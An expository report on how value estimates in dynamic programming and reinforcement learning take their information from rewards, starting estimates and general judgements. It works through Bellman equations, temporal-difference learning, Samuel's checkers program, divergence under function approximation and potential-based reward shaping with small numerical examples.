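# Where an agent's values get their information: feedback, starting estimates and abstract judgements in dynamic programming

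## What is a value estimate, and what does it take as given?

Dynamic programming is a method for making decisions over many steps, developed by the mathematician Richard Bellman in the 1950s. There are soon too many possible courses of action to compare in full, so the planner attaches a number to each situation that might arise and looks only one step ahead. It scores each move by adding the immediate payoff to the number attached to the situation the move leads to. Economists use the method to study saving and investment, and engineers use it to control machines. It also underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward by trial and error, which has brought the method into psychology and neuroscience.

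A value estimate is a number attached to a situation, and each one depends on others. The estimate for this afternoon depends on the estimate for this evening, which depends on the estimate for tomorrow. The chain must eventually reach a number that did not come from another value estimate. A designer may have written that number down, natural selection may have built it into a nervous system, or the agent may have accepted somebody's word that cruelty is bad. The arithmetic is the same in every case. It is an open question which of these sources an agent's values rest on, and what could correct those values if they are wrong.

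### Utility and expected utility

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by an agent's own standards. Until the early twentieth century, most writers understood it more narrowly as a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of notes on decision theory, separates two ideas that this usage conflated. In ethics, "utility" often means welfare, while in the theory of rational choice it means whatever motivates the agent. Those motives can include bodily cravings, moral commitments, love, or a picture of the kind of person one wants to be. This report uses the motivational sense, in which a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades may be maximising utility.

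The definition does not require the motives to be good. The notes describe a person in an abusive relationship whose strongest desire is to please her partner. Her choices may fit her utilities perfectly, and if they do, an onlooker who thinks she is making a mistake has to find it in the utilities.

An agent can rarely be certain what an act will lead to, so it needs a way to value the act across its possible outcomes. The act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of those outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an act has a one-in-four chance of yielding something worth 20 and otherwise yields nothing, its expected utility is 5. Under standard decision theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

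Beliefs therefore enter into most of what an agent wants. A person who wants a hammer to hang a picture wants it only because she believes it will do the job, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls such a desire derived. A basic desire has no such support, as when someone with a headache simply wants it gone. The notes imagine an agent with two basic desires, to be free from pain and to be admired. She assigns utility 5 to admiration without pain, 1 to admiration with pain, 0 to neither, and −5 to pain without admiration. The utility of pain then depends on how likely she thinks it is that people would admire her while she was in pain. If she is 90 per cent sure that they would, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. If she is only 10 per cent sure, it is −4.4. Evidence can therefore change the utility of pain a great deal without changing any of the four utilities she started with.

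The philosopher David Hume held that no evidence or argument could count against basic desires. In his example, someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not going against reason. Philosophers still dispute this, but dynamic programming works as though Hume were right, since it recomputes the derived figures without changing the basic ones.

### Reward, discounting and the Bellman equation

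In reinforcement learning the good and the bad arrive in instalments. At each step the learner receives a number, the reward, and its task is to collect as much as it can in the long run. Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 by which the agent multiplies value one step later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it is one step away and as 8.1 when it is two steps away. The total discounted reward from now on is

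r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The value of a situation is the total that an agent starting there can expect, and a value estimate is the agent's current figure for it. Reward and value can differ sharply. An hour in the dentist's chair brings poor reward and may still have high value, because of the years of sound teeth that follow.

How much an agent can expect depends on what it will go on to do, so the definition needs a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Write π(s) for the action that the policy picks in situation s, r(s, a) for the expected immediate reward of taking action a there, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that situation s′ comes next. The total above splits into its first term and γ times everything after it, and the expectation of everything after it is just the value of the next situation. The result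 is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

V^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′)

The sum runs over every situation that might follow. For an agent that always chooses as well as possible, the equation contains a maximum over the available actions:

V^opt(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^opt(s′) ]

Both forms assume that a description of the present situation includes everything from the past that bears on what happens next.

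A very small example shows the mechanism. Situation A leads to B, B leads to C, and leaving C pays 10 and ends the episode. No other step pays anything, there is no uncertainty, and γ is 0.9. Nothing follows the end, so the end has value 0. Working backwards:

V(C) = 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10

V(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

All three figures derive from the single 10. Replacing it with x makes them x, 0.9x and 0.81x. If x is 0, all three are 0, and if x is −10, the agent should give up some reward to avoid A.

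The same holds for problems of any size. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations for all the situations form a system of linear equations. As long as γ is below 1, the system has exactly one solution, V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where r is the list of rewards, P is the table of transition probabilities, and I is the identity matrix. Tripling every reward triples every value. P contains all the agent's beliefs about what leads to what. These beliefs determine how far and in which direction value spreads, but if every reward is zero, every value is zero whatever the beliefs are.

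This is still true when the agent has a choice. If B has a second exit that ends the episode with a reward of 9.5, the optimal value of B is the larger of 9.5 and 9, the value of A rises to 8.55, and the agent does best to take it. That decision is correct given rewards of 9.5 and 10, but both numbers came from outside the calculation.

If a programmer typed a reward of 10 but meant −10, the values 10, 9 and 8.1 would still solve the Bellman equation exactly. An agent can use the equation to check whether its value estimates agree with one another and with the rewards, but not whether the rewards themselves are right.

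### Why representation theorems do not fill the gap

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) summarises a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about agents that rank gambles. If an agent's ranking meets four conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness). If it ranks one gamble above a second and the second above a third, it ranks the first above the third (transitivity). Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order (independence). No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability of it could not be outweighed by something else (continuity). These conditions do not determine which utility function it is, so the theorem does not explain where an agent's utilities come from.

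Suppose someone ranks a holiday above a day at home, and a day at home above a day in hospital. We can give the holiday utility 1 and the hospital utility 0. The utility of the day at home is then the probability p at which she is indifferent between having that day for certain and taking a gamble with chance p of the holiday and chance 1 − p of the hospital. If p is 0.95, the day at home has utility 0.95. This number comes from a preference she already had. The theorem applies in the same way to a person who likes hospitals best, as long as that person ranks gambles just as coherently.

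In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both a probability function and a utility function from an agent's preferences among acts with uncertain outcomes, so probabilities no longer had to be given either. His result still takes as given the preferences and a description of the outcomes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of Emily, who is undecided between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red, and then refuses £1 to swap. No utility function fits her behaviour if the outcomes are just "red mug" and "blue mug", but one does if they include "giving up a thing I own". The axioms do not determine which description is correct. That depends on what Emily cares about, which is what we are trying to find out.

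Preferences must meet still stricter conditions for step-by-step rewards to capture them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) discusses a result by Bowling and colleagues that an ordinary reward function can capture a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, γ-temporal indifference. Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that putting the same step in front of two possible futures shrinks the gap between them by the factor γ. Abel and colleagues doubt that every goal meets all five. Completeness requires a ranking of every pair, but happiness and justice, in their example, may not be comparable. Independence rules out some familiar attitudes to risk. Theorems of this type therefore take preferences as given and apply only to those that satisfy the axioms.

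Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, builds the theory in the other direction, taking probabilities and utilities as given and deriving from them what an agent ought to prefer. He objects that on the usual reading of Savage, the advice to maximise expected utility is not advice, because utilities are by definition whatever numbers match the agent's preferences, and so an agent cannot have the utilities and fail to follow them. He begins with a narrow principle of dominance and extends it through indifference, so that an agent that ought to prefer X to Y, and to be indifferent between Y and Z, ought to prefer X to Z. With some natural assumptions this yields every preference that classical expected utility theory yields, and Easwaran proves that the resulting preferences are consistent, whereas a representation theorem assumes consistency. He does not claim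 to have refuted the orthodox view. His order of explanation is closer to the way a planner uses its numbers, but it openly assumes the utilities. Both approaches therefore take something evaluative as given, either preferences or utilities.

### Where information about value can enter

If the Bellman equation only passes value along, it is worth asking at which points value can get in. There are four.

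- Step rewards, such as the 10 for leaving C.
- The values of end states. A chess programmer can write down 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for a draw. A program that looks only a few moves ahead also needs a figure for each position at which it stops looking, and for that program those positions are end states. In the example, leaving C could pay nothing and the end state could have a value of about 11.11. Since 0.9 × 11.11 is 10, the values of A, B and C come out as before.
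- Starting estimates, the values that an agent assigns before it has had any feedback. An agent that begins with 20 for B will at first act as though B were worth 20. If it goes on to solve the equation completely, with γ below 1, the rewards settle the answer and the 20 leaves no trace. An agent that learns gradually, by a method such as temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted next estimate, may act on the 20 for a long time.
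- Judgements about general propositions, such as "fairness is good" or "lying is wrong". A parent or a book can supply them, and so can the agent's own reflection.

General judgements are by far the hardest to fit into the equation, which has no term for them. V takes a situation and returns a number, but "fairness is good" neither describes a situation nor gives a number. It is relevant to a huge range of situations, most of which the agent will never meet.

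The judgement that fairness is good can be translated into rewards by adding a bonus for every fair situation, but it doesn't specify the size of the bonus. If B is fair and the bonus is 2, V(B) rises from 9 to 11 and V(A) from 8.1 to 9.9. The person who told the agent that fairness is good did not choose 2 over 0.1 or 50. She also did not intend what happens if the agent can wait at B and collect the bonus again at every step. Waiting there forever is worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20 and moving on is worth 11, so the best policy never reaches C. The bonus may also count fairness twice, since whoever chose the reward of 10 may already have had fairness in mind.

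Before any of this, the agent needs a way to tell which situations are fair. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an essay on the foundations of rational preference, shows how hard this becomes if utility is a function of complete physical descriptions of the world. An agent that cares about beauty or consciousness would need a utility function that could detect them from the positions of particles. The essay instead draws on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's notion of desirability, which is the value of a proposition being true, at any level of detail. The agent can then value "the outcome is fair" without first assigning a value to every world in which it is true. A reviewer of the essay agreed that the difficulty is real but thought this only hinted at a solution, because it leaves open how an agent should revise such values when it observes something new.

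## How do value estimates grow out of feedback?

The rewards in a problem determine the right value for every situation, but the agent still has to work those values out. Solving all the Bellman equations at once is practical only when there are few of them. Agents usually start with a table of guesses and improve it by repeating one small calculation. Value iteration does this when the agent already knows the rewards and transition probabilities, while temporal-difference learning is for an agent that has to find out about them by acting.

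### Value iteration

Value iteration turns the Bellman equation into an instruction. The agent fills a table V₀ with any numbers it likes, usually zeros, and then computes each new table from the last one:

V_{k+1}(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_k(s′) ]

A sweep is one pass through all the situations. In the earlier chain from A to B to C, the reward for leaving C is 10 and γ is 0.9. If all estimates start at 0, the first sweep sets C to 10 but leaves A and B at 0, because their updates use the next situation's estimate from before the sweep. The effect of the reward then moves back one step per sweep, so the second sweep sets B to 9 and the third sets A to 8.1. A fourth changes nothing.

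An agent can also overwrite old values as it goes, and then the order matters. Updating in the order C, B, A takes one sweep, while A, B, C takes three. Sutton and Barto (2018) note in their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, that overwriting is usually faster. They add that with γ below 1, the agent may update situations in any order, as long as it never permanently stops updating any of them.

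Their example of a gambler shows the same movement in a larger problem. He bets whole dollars on coin flips until he has $100 or nothing, and he wins each flip with probability 0.4. The only reward is 1 for reaching $100, and there is no discounting, so the value of a sum is his chance of reaching $100 from there. All the estimates start at zero. The first sweep gives 0.4 to every sum from $50 up, since he can stake enough to finish on one flip. The second gives 0.16 to sums from $25 to $49, from which he needs two wins. It also raises sums of $75 and over to 0.64, because a gambler with $75 can stake $25 and still have $50 if he loses. Later sweeps fill in the finer differences, and every value in the finished table is some fraction of the single reward of 1.

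Sweeping works only if the agent knows the rewards and probabilities in advance and can update every situation. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ situations, so a computer that updated a million a second would need over three million years for one sweep.

### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning needs no such knowledge. The agent acts, sees which situation comes next and what reward it gets, and adjusts one estimate:

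V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The learning rate α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. The bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and what one further step suggests. (Neuroscientists have linked the activity of dopamine neurons to an error of this kind.)

Suppose the agent walks the chain repeatedly, with every estimate starting at 0 and α at 0.5, and updates each situation's estimate as it leaves. On the first pass, leaving A gives no reward and B's estimate is 0, so A's estimate stays at 0. B's also stays at 0, because C's estimate is still 0. Leaving C gives a reward of 10, so C's estimate moves halfway there, to 5. On the second pass, A's estimate stays at 0 because B's is still 0 when the agent leaves A. B's estimate then moves halfway from 0 to 4.5 (0.9 × 5), reaching 2.25, and C's rises to 7.5. A's estimate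 first rises on the third pass, when B's is above 0.

| After pass | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 10 | 7.66 | 8.90 | 9.99 |
| Solution | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The agent has made two passes from A and collected a reward of 10 at the end of each, but its estimate for A has not changed.

On this chain, the agent would learn faster if it recorded its rewards until the end and then moved each estimate halfway to the total it had received. Its estimate for A would be 4.05 after one pass. Bootstrapping helps when experiences overlap. Suppose that after the ten passes the agent reaches B from a new situation, D. As it leaves D, its estimate for D rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 8.90, or about 4, before the episode is over. If the reward at C depends on luck, bootstrapping also helps because the estimate for B draws on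 ten earlier trips, while one trip from D to the end samples that luck only once.

The rule moves the earlier estimate towards the later one and leaves the later one unchanged. Sutton and Barto show that an agent can learn wrong values if it instead adjusts all its estimates together to minimise the average squared error. In their example, a coin flip leads from a starting situation either to Up, which gives a reward of 1 when the agent leaves it, or to Down, which gives no reward. Without discounting, Up is worth 1, Down is worth 0 and the start is worth 0.5. With these correct values, the first step always has an error of 0.5, because the estimate rises to 1 or falls to 0, and the second step has no error. The average squared error is 1/8. If the agent instead values Up at 0.75 and Down at 0.25, every step has an error of 0.25, and the average squared error falls to 1/16, even though two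 of the estimates are now wrong. The agent has moved its estimate for Up away from the reward that always follows and towards an estimate made before the coin flip.

### What the equations settle on their own

The discount factor, and whether the problem has rewards, affect how much we can conclude from an agent's value estimates agreeing with one another.

With γ below 1 and known rewards, only one table of estimates is consistent. The matrix formula showed this for a fixed policy, and another argument extends it to an agent that chooses its actions. Consider any two tables, with d the largest gap between them across all situations, and suppose both are updated once. For any given action, the two new scores contain the same reward, so they differ by γ times a weighted average of the old gaps, which is at most γd. Choosing the best action cannot widen this difference, because if every action's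 score differs by at most γd between the tables, so does the highest score. Each update therefore shrinks the largest gap to at most γ times its old size, which makes it what mathematicians call a contraction.

A solution is a table that the update leaves unchanged. If U and V are both solutions, the update keeps the gap between them at d. But the update also shrinks that gap to γd or less, so d must be 0 and there is at most one solution. A solution exists because each sweep changes the table by at most γ times as much as the sweep before, so the tables converge to a limit that the update leaves unchanged. When γ is 0.9, 22 sweeps are enough to bring any table to within a tenth of its original distance from the solution, and when γ is 0.99, 230 are enough.

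The same reasoning lets an agent judge how far off its estimates are. If one more update would change no entry by more than ε, then every entry is within ε ÷ (1 − γ) of the solution. With γ at 0.9 and changes of at most 0.1, no entry is off by more than 1. Close agreement between the current and updated entries is good evidence of accuracy here, but only because every update includes the rewards.

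Now suppose X always leads to Y, Y always leads back to X, and neither step gives a reward. With γ at 0.9, V(X) = 0.9 V(Y) and V(Y) = 0.9 V(X). This means V(X) = 0.81 V(X), so both values must be 0. If an agent started with estimates of 100 for both, they would be below 10 after 22 sweeps and would keep falling. The zeros don't show that X and Y are worthless, because the agent would also get them if its designer had forgotten to enter the rewards.

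Without discounting, the values no longer have to be zero. The two equations become V(X) = V(Y) and V(Y) = V(X), and any shared number satisfies them. A table with 7 for both X and Y is consistent, and so is one with −1,000 for both, so the agent cannot learn how good X and Y are from consistency alone. The contraction argument no longer singles out one solution, because multiplying a gap by 1 does not shrink it.

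Adding rewards does not always solve this. If moving from X to Y gives a reward of 1 and moving back gives a reward of −1, V(X) must exceed V(Y) by 1, but any two values with that difference are consistent with the rewards. The agent can therefore tell that X is better than Y, but not whether entering the loop is better than taking a certain reward of 5 somewhere else.

Sutton and Barto note that the value equations for a fixed policy have exactly one solution, even without discounting, if the policy is certain to reach an end from every situation. Suppose neither step in the loop gives any reward, but each time the agent is at Y, the episode has a one in ten chance of ending with a reward of 5. Then V(X) = V(Y) and V(Y) = 0.9 V(X) + 0.5, so both values must be 5.

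### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel built a checkers program that learned largely by making its own scores agree with each other. Its history shows how much this kind of learning depends on the few things that are held fixed. Samuel wrote a checkers program for the IBM 701 in 1952, completed a version that learned in 1955, and demonstrated it on television in 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn to outplay its programmer in 8 to 10 hours of play.

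The program looked between three and twenty moves ahead and scored each position it reached. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would choose the moves with the highest scores and its opponent would choose those with the lowest. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as how many moves each side had available and who controlled the centre of the board.

Samuel let the program change the weight of every feature except piece advantage, which compared the two sides' pieces and counted kings for more than ordinary men. He called the sign of that weight "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". With the sign reversed, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and learning would have made it better at it.

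Samuel tried two ways of learning. The first, rote learning, stored positions from earlier games with the scores that the search had passed back to them. If the search reached a stored position three moves ahead, and that position's score already came from a three-move search, the new search in effect looked six moves ahead. This is quite literally bootstrapping. At first, the scores didn't favour moves that brought a win closer. With two kings against one, for example, almost every line of play led to a win, so a move that wasted time scored as well as one that made progress. Samuel fixed this by slightly reducing the size of a score for each move it was passed back, which has much the same effect as a discount factor. Several of his early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked this reduction. With about 53,000 positions stored, the program played like a rather better-than-average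 novice.

The second method changed the weights. After each of its moves, the program compared the score it had given its previous position with the score that a fresh search passed back to the present one. If the later score was higher, the features that had counted in favour of the earlier position needed more weight, and those that had counted against it needed less. If the later score was lower, the opposite was true. The program kept a running record of how well each feature's sign matched the direction of these changes and set the weights from that record. Samuel wanted the score for the current position to "look like that calculated for the terminal board position" of the most likely line of play.

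He saw that the program had to measure its improvement with the same scoring formula it was trying to improve. He answered that looking ahead makes a crude formula more reliable, and the fixed weight on piece advantage helps explain why. Suppose the two sides have equal pieces, the program has more moves available than its opponent, and a few moves later it wins a piece. The score goes up because of piece advantage, whose weight the program cannot change, and over many games such episodes increase the weight on mobility. Piece advantage plays the same role as the 10 at C, and mobility gets its weight the way B gets its 9.

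The formula could still end up giving every position the same score, which would agree perfectly with all later scores but be useless for choosing moves. In a footnote, Samuel imagined a program whose only features never changed, such as the number of squares on the board, and wrote that the forced inclusion of piece advantage prevents this outcome. Sutton and Barto argue that the fixed term makes the outcome less likely but does not rule it out, because the adjustable weights could take values that cancel it. If some adjustable feature closely tracked piece advantage, a large enough negative weight on it would bring every score close to zero, leaving no errors to correct. Sutton and Barto are right in principle. Whether this could have happened to Samuel's program depends on whether any combination of his 38 adjustable features could track piece advantage that closely, and on how large the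 weights could grow.

Sutton and Barto trace the weakness to the fact that the program received no reward for winning and, in learning, did not treat the positions that end a game differently from others. Samuel's paper describes two ways in which results still had some influence. A change in score large enough to indicate an almost certain win or loss counted four times as much as an ordinary one. Samuel also had two copies of the program play each other. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set the leading weight in Alpha's formula to zero. The outcome of a game could therefore determine which formula was kept, but not which feature had caused a loss.

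Even so, the learning was erratic. In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12. At least 20 features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so what had counted as a strength now counted as a weakness. Fairly good amateurs called the program "tricky but beatable". Samuel then slowed the introduction of new features, made the corrections more cautious, and required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. He warned that the two sets were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped the copying during some of the second set.

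Samuel thought of learning as a search for the highest point in a landscape with many lower peaks. He explained the bad spells as the program getting stuck on a lower peak, and zeroing the leading weight was meant to move it off. Sutton and Barto suggest instead that the program may have settled on scores that agreed with each other but had little to do with winning. (They describe the zeroing as Samuel's own intervention, but his paper describes an automatic rule, with intervention by hand as a further option.) A reset would help under either explanation, so its success doesn't show which is right. A better test would be whether high scores still correlated with wins during a bad spell.

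Samuel's one measure that did not depend on the program's own scores was how often it chose the masters' moves when following recorded games. At first he used this mainly for testing and did not reward the program for matching the masters. The later version, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), learned extensively from recorded games. It also searched deeper and used a different kind of scoring table. It played much better but still could not beat masters.

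In the 1990s the computer scientist Gerald Tesauro applied much the same idea to backgammon, but he gave his program, TD-Gammon, a reward for winning. It began with small random weights, and its first games against itself often ran to hundreds or thousands of moves before one side won almost by accident. Sutton and Barto report that after about 300,000 games it played about as well as the best earlier programs, which had relied on extensive expert knowledge. Backgammon is a different game and Tesauro used a neural network, so the reward cannot explain all of the program's success. But the reward did rule out Samuel's empty solution, because a constant score cannot match both a win and a loss.

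### When the estimates settle

Programs used temporal-difference methods for decades before there was much theory about them. Sutton (1988) pointed out that researchers had only studied them as parts of larger systems, and that nobody understood why they worked. There are now proofs that, for a fixed policy and γ below 1, the estimates converge to the solution of the Bellman equation under three conditions.

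The first is that learning is tabular, meaning the agent keeps a separate number for each situation and can change one without changing the others. The second is that the agent keeps visiting every situation indefinitely. If it stops visiting a situation, the estimate there stays at its last value, and if it never visits, the starting estimate never changes.

The remaining condition concerns the learning rate, α. The estimates in the A-B-C chain converge with α fixed at 0.5 because nothing in the chain is random. Suppose instead that leaving C gives a reward of either 20 or 0, with equal probability. The right value is still 10, but each reward moves the estimate halfway to 20 or halfway to 0, so it never settles. In the long run, its typical distance from 10 (the standard deviation) is about 5.8. For the estimate to settle, the agent has to reduce α as it gains experience. If α is 1 on the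 first visit, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, the estimate for C is the average of the rewards so far, which converges to 10.

The steps can also shrink too fast. If leaving C always gives a reward of 10, and the steps are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the estimate climbs from 0 and levels off at about 4.2, however many times the agent returns. Formally, the step sizes for each situation must add up to infinity, while their squares must add up to a finite number. The first condition lets the estimate move as far as it needs to, and the second makes the effect of random variation in the feedback die away.

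### How bootstrapping can diverge

Backgammon has too many positions for a program to store a separate value estimate for each one. Samuel's and Tesauro's programs both computed estimates from features of the position, using weights that many positions share. This method, called function approximation, lets a program estimate the value of positions it has never seen, but changing a weight to correct one estimate also changes others.

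The smallest example in Sutton and Barto has two situations and a single weight, w. The estimate for the first situation is w and the estimate for the second is 2w. The first always leads to the second, and there are no rewards, so both true values are 0, which w = 0 would give. Suppose w starts at 10, with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1. When the agent moves from the first situation to the second, its estimate for the first is 10, while the discounted estimate for the second is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The error is 8, and w rises by a tenth of that, to 10.8. This also raises the second estimate, from 20 to 21.6, so the next error is larger, at 8.64. Each update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1), which here is 1.08, and after thirty updates w is about 100. With γ above 0.5, w grows without limit, and a smaller α only slows the growth.

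In a table, the first estimate would rise towards 18 and stop there instead of growing without limit. It would still be wrong, because the agent has had no chance to correct the 20. The contraction argument relies on the agent being able to change each estimate without changing the others. Here, any increase in the first estimate raises the second by twice as much, which outweighs the shrinking by γ.

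The growth also depends on the agent not learning from what comes after the second situation. Suppose the episode ends there, with no reward. An update on that last step pulls the second estimate towards 0 and multiplies w by 0.6. An agent that learns from both steps on every pass multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6, or about 0.65, and soon gets close to the right answer. One update on the last step for every six on the first is still enough to bring w down, but one for every seven is not.

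In off-policy learning, an agent learns about one policy from the behaviour of another, so it can easily see too little of the last step. Suppose it wants to know the value of always carrying on to the end, but its data come from someone who usually turns aside at the second situation. Those turns are no evidence about carrying on, so the agent doesn't update from them. It keeps learning from the first step but rarely learns from the second.

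This example is only a fragment of a problem, but Baird's counterexample is a complete one. It has seven situations, eight weights and no rewards, and some settings of the weights give exactly the right values. The weights still grow without limit if the agent updates all seven situations equally often, even when it knows every transition probability. They converge if it updates each situation as often as the policy it is evaluating would visit it.

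Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the "deadly triad". They say that an agent with any two of the three can avoid the instability, though bootstrapping with some contrived nonlinear approximations can diverge without off-policy data. They see no way to give up function approximation in large problems. Learning only from the policy's own behaviour is often good enough, but it rules out learning about many policies from one stream of experience. An agent that gives up bootstrapping waits for the whole run of rewards before changing an estimate. This prevents this kind of runaway growth, because the agent compares each estimate with actual rewards. However, it must store everything that happens in the meantime, and on many problems it learns more slowly.

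## What do the starting estimates contribute?

All the methods so far begin with numbers that did not come from feedback. These are often zeros, but a designer who knows something about the problem can choose better ones. On the chain from A to B to C, starting estimates of 8.1, 9 and 10 would give the agent everything it could learn from walking the chain. However, the update rules are the same for good guesses and random ones, and gradually replace both.

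### How starting estimates fade

Each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Guaranteeing that this error halves takes 7 sweeps when γ is 0.9 and 69 when γ is 0.99. An agent that gives more weight to the distant future can therefore take much longer to reduce the errors in its starting estimates.

In many problems, the starting estimates lose their influence faster than this. Three sweeps of the chain give the exact values whatever the starting estimates, because every path reaches the end within three steps and the end's value is fixed at 0. The influence fades slowly in problems such as the endless loop between X and Y, where the starting estimates keep feeding back into later ones.

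For a temporal-difference learner, the learning rate α matters too. After n visits to C, the starting estimate for C has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ. Estimates for situations further from the reward take longer to correct, because the learner updates them towards other estimates that are still wrong. If A, B and C all start at 20 and α is 0.1, ten passes bring C down to 13.5 but A only to 17.7. After fifty passes A is at 9.1, still 1 too high.

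Much of the theory concerns Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that estimates a value for each action in each situation. This action value, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward expected from taking action a in situation s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that Q-learning eventually converges to the right values from any starting estimates if the learning rate falls suitably. But *Learning rate that does not start at 1*, a set of notes on Q-learning, points out that every actual run is finite, so the initial bias may remain when learning stops. An agent that made only ten passes of the chain would finish with an estimate for A more than twice the true value.

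That error would do no harm if every alternative to A were overvalued by the same amount, because choices depend on how the available actions compare. For the same reason, one can add a class of extra rewards without changing what the agent should do.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often try to speed up learning by paying an agent small extra rewards for progress, a practice known as shaping. It can easily go wrong. In the earlier example of a fairness bonus, an extra 2 for every step spent at B made it best to wait there forever and never collect the 10. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives each situation a number called its potential, written Φ (phi), and adds this to the reward for each move:

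F = γΦ(next) − Φ(current)

The agent receives extra reward when it enters a situation with high potential and an offsetting penalty when it leaves. Suppose B has a potential of 2, everywhere else has 0, and γ is 0.9. Moving from A to B then adds 1.8 to the reward, each step of waiting at B subtracts 0.2, and moving on to C subtracts 2. From B, waiting forever is worth −0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = −2, and moving on is worth 9 − 2 = 7. Without the extra rewards, these values were 0 and 9. Both have fallen by 2, so moving on is still better by 9.

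The same thing happens with any potential. Grześ sets out the sum for an episode that passes through situations s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_N. The extra rewards, discounted to the start, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the term for every other situation between the first and the last. The sum telescopes to γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the last situation has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to nothing, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way the extra total depends on where the agent starts and not on the route it takes, so

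Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the best action is still the best.

The potential at the end of an episode must be 0 for this to work. Grześ gives the example of an agent choosing between two exits, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a situation with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the worse exit has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. The potential must also be 0 when an episode stops because time has run out.

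Even adding the same amount to every reward can break the rule. Müller and Kudenko (2025) observe in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c is the same as shaping with a potential of c ÷ (γ − 1) everywhere, which is safe only if the task never ends. In the version of the chain where B has a second exit, taking that exit is worth 9.5 and going on through C is worth 9. If every reward rises by 1, the exit is worth 10.5, but an agent going through C collects the extra 1 twice, so that route is worth 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.9 and becomes the better choice.

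Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the rewards other than potential-based shaping or rescaling all of them can make a worse policy look best in some problem, unless the designer knows more about the problem. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result, showing that potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition when the designer knows certain things about which situations lead to which. A designer who adds any other kind of reward should therefore assume that it may change the agent's goal, unless there is a special reason to think otherwise.

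### Shaping as a change of starting estimates

Four years later, Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) showed that an agent can get the effect of these extra rewards without receiving them. The paper compares two Q-learners that have the same experiences. One receives the shaped rewards and starts with a table of action values. The other receives the ordinary rewards and starts with the same table, except that each value is raised by the potential of its situation.

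Q-learning moves an action value by α times an error. For the learner with shaped rewards, the error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

As long as the other learner's values are all higher by Φ, its error is

r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same quantity. Each experience therefore changes both tables by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at Φ. If the learners choose by comparing the action values within a situation, as almost all learners do, both also have the same probability of taking any given action next. Wiewiora proves this for Q-learning with a table and says that it extends to other temporal-difference methods. This equivalence requires a fixed potential. Müller and Kudenko report that shaping with a potential that varies over time still leaves the best policy unchanged, but that no simple change to the starting values reproduces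 it.

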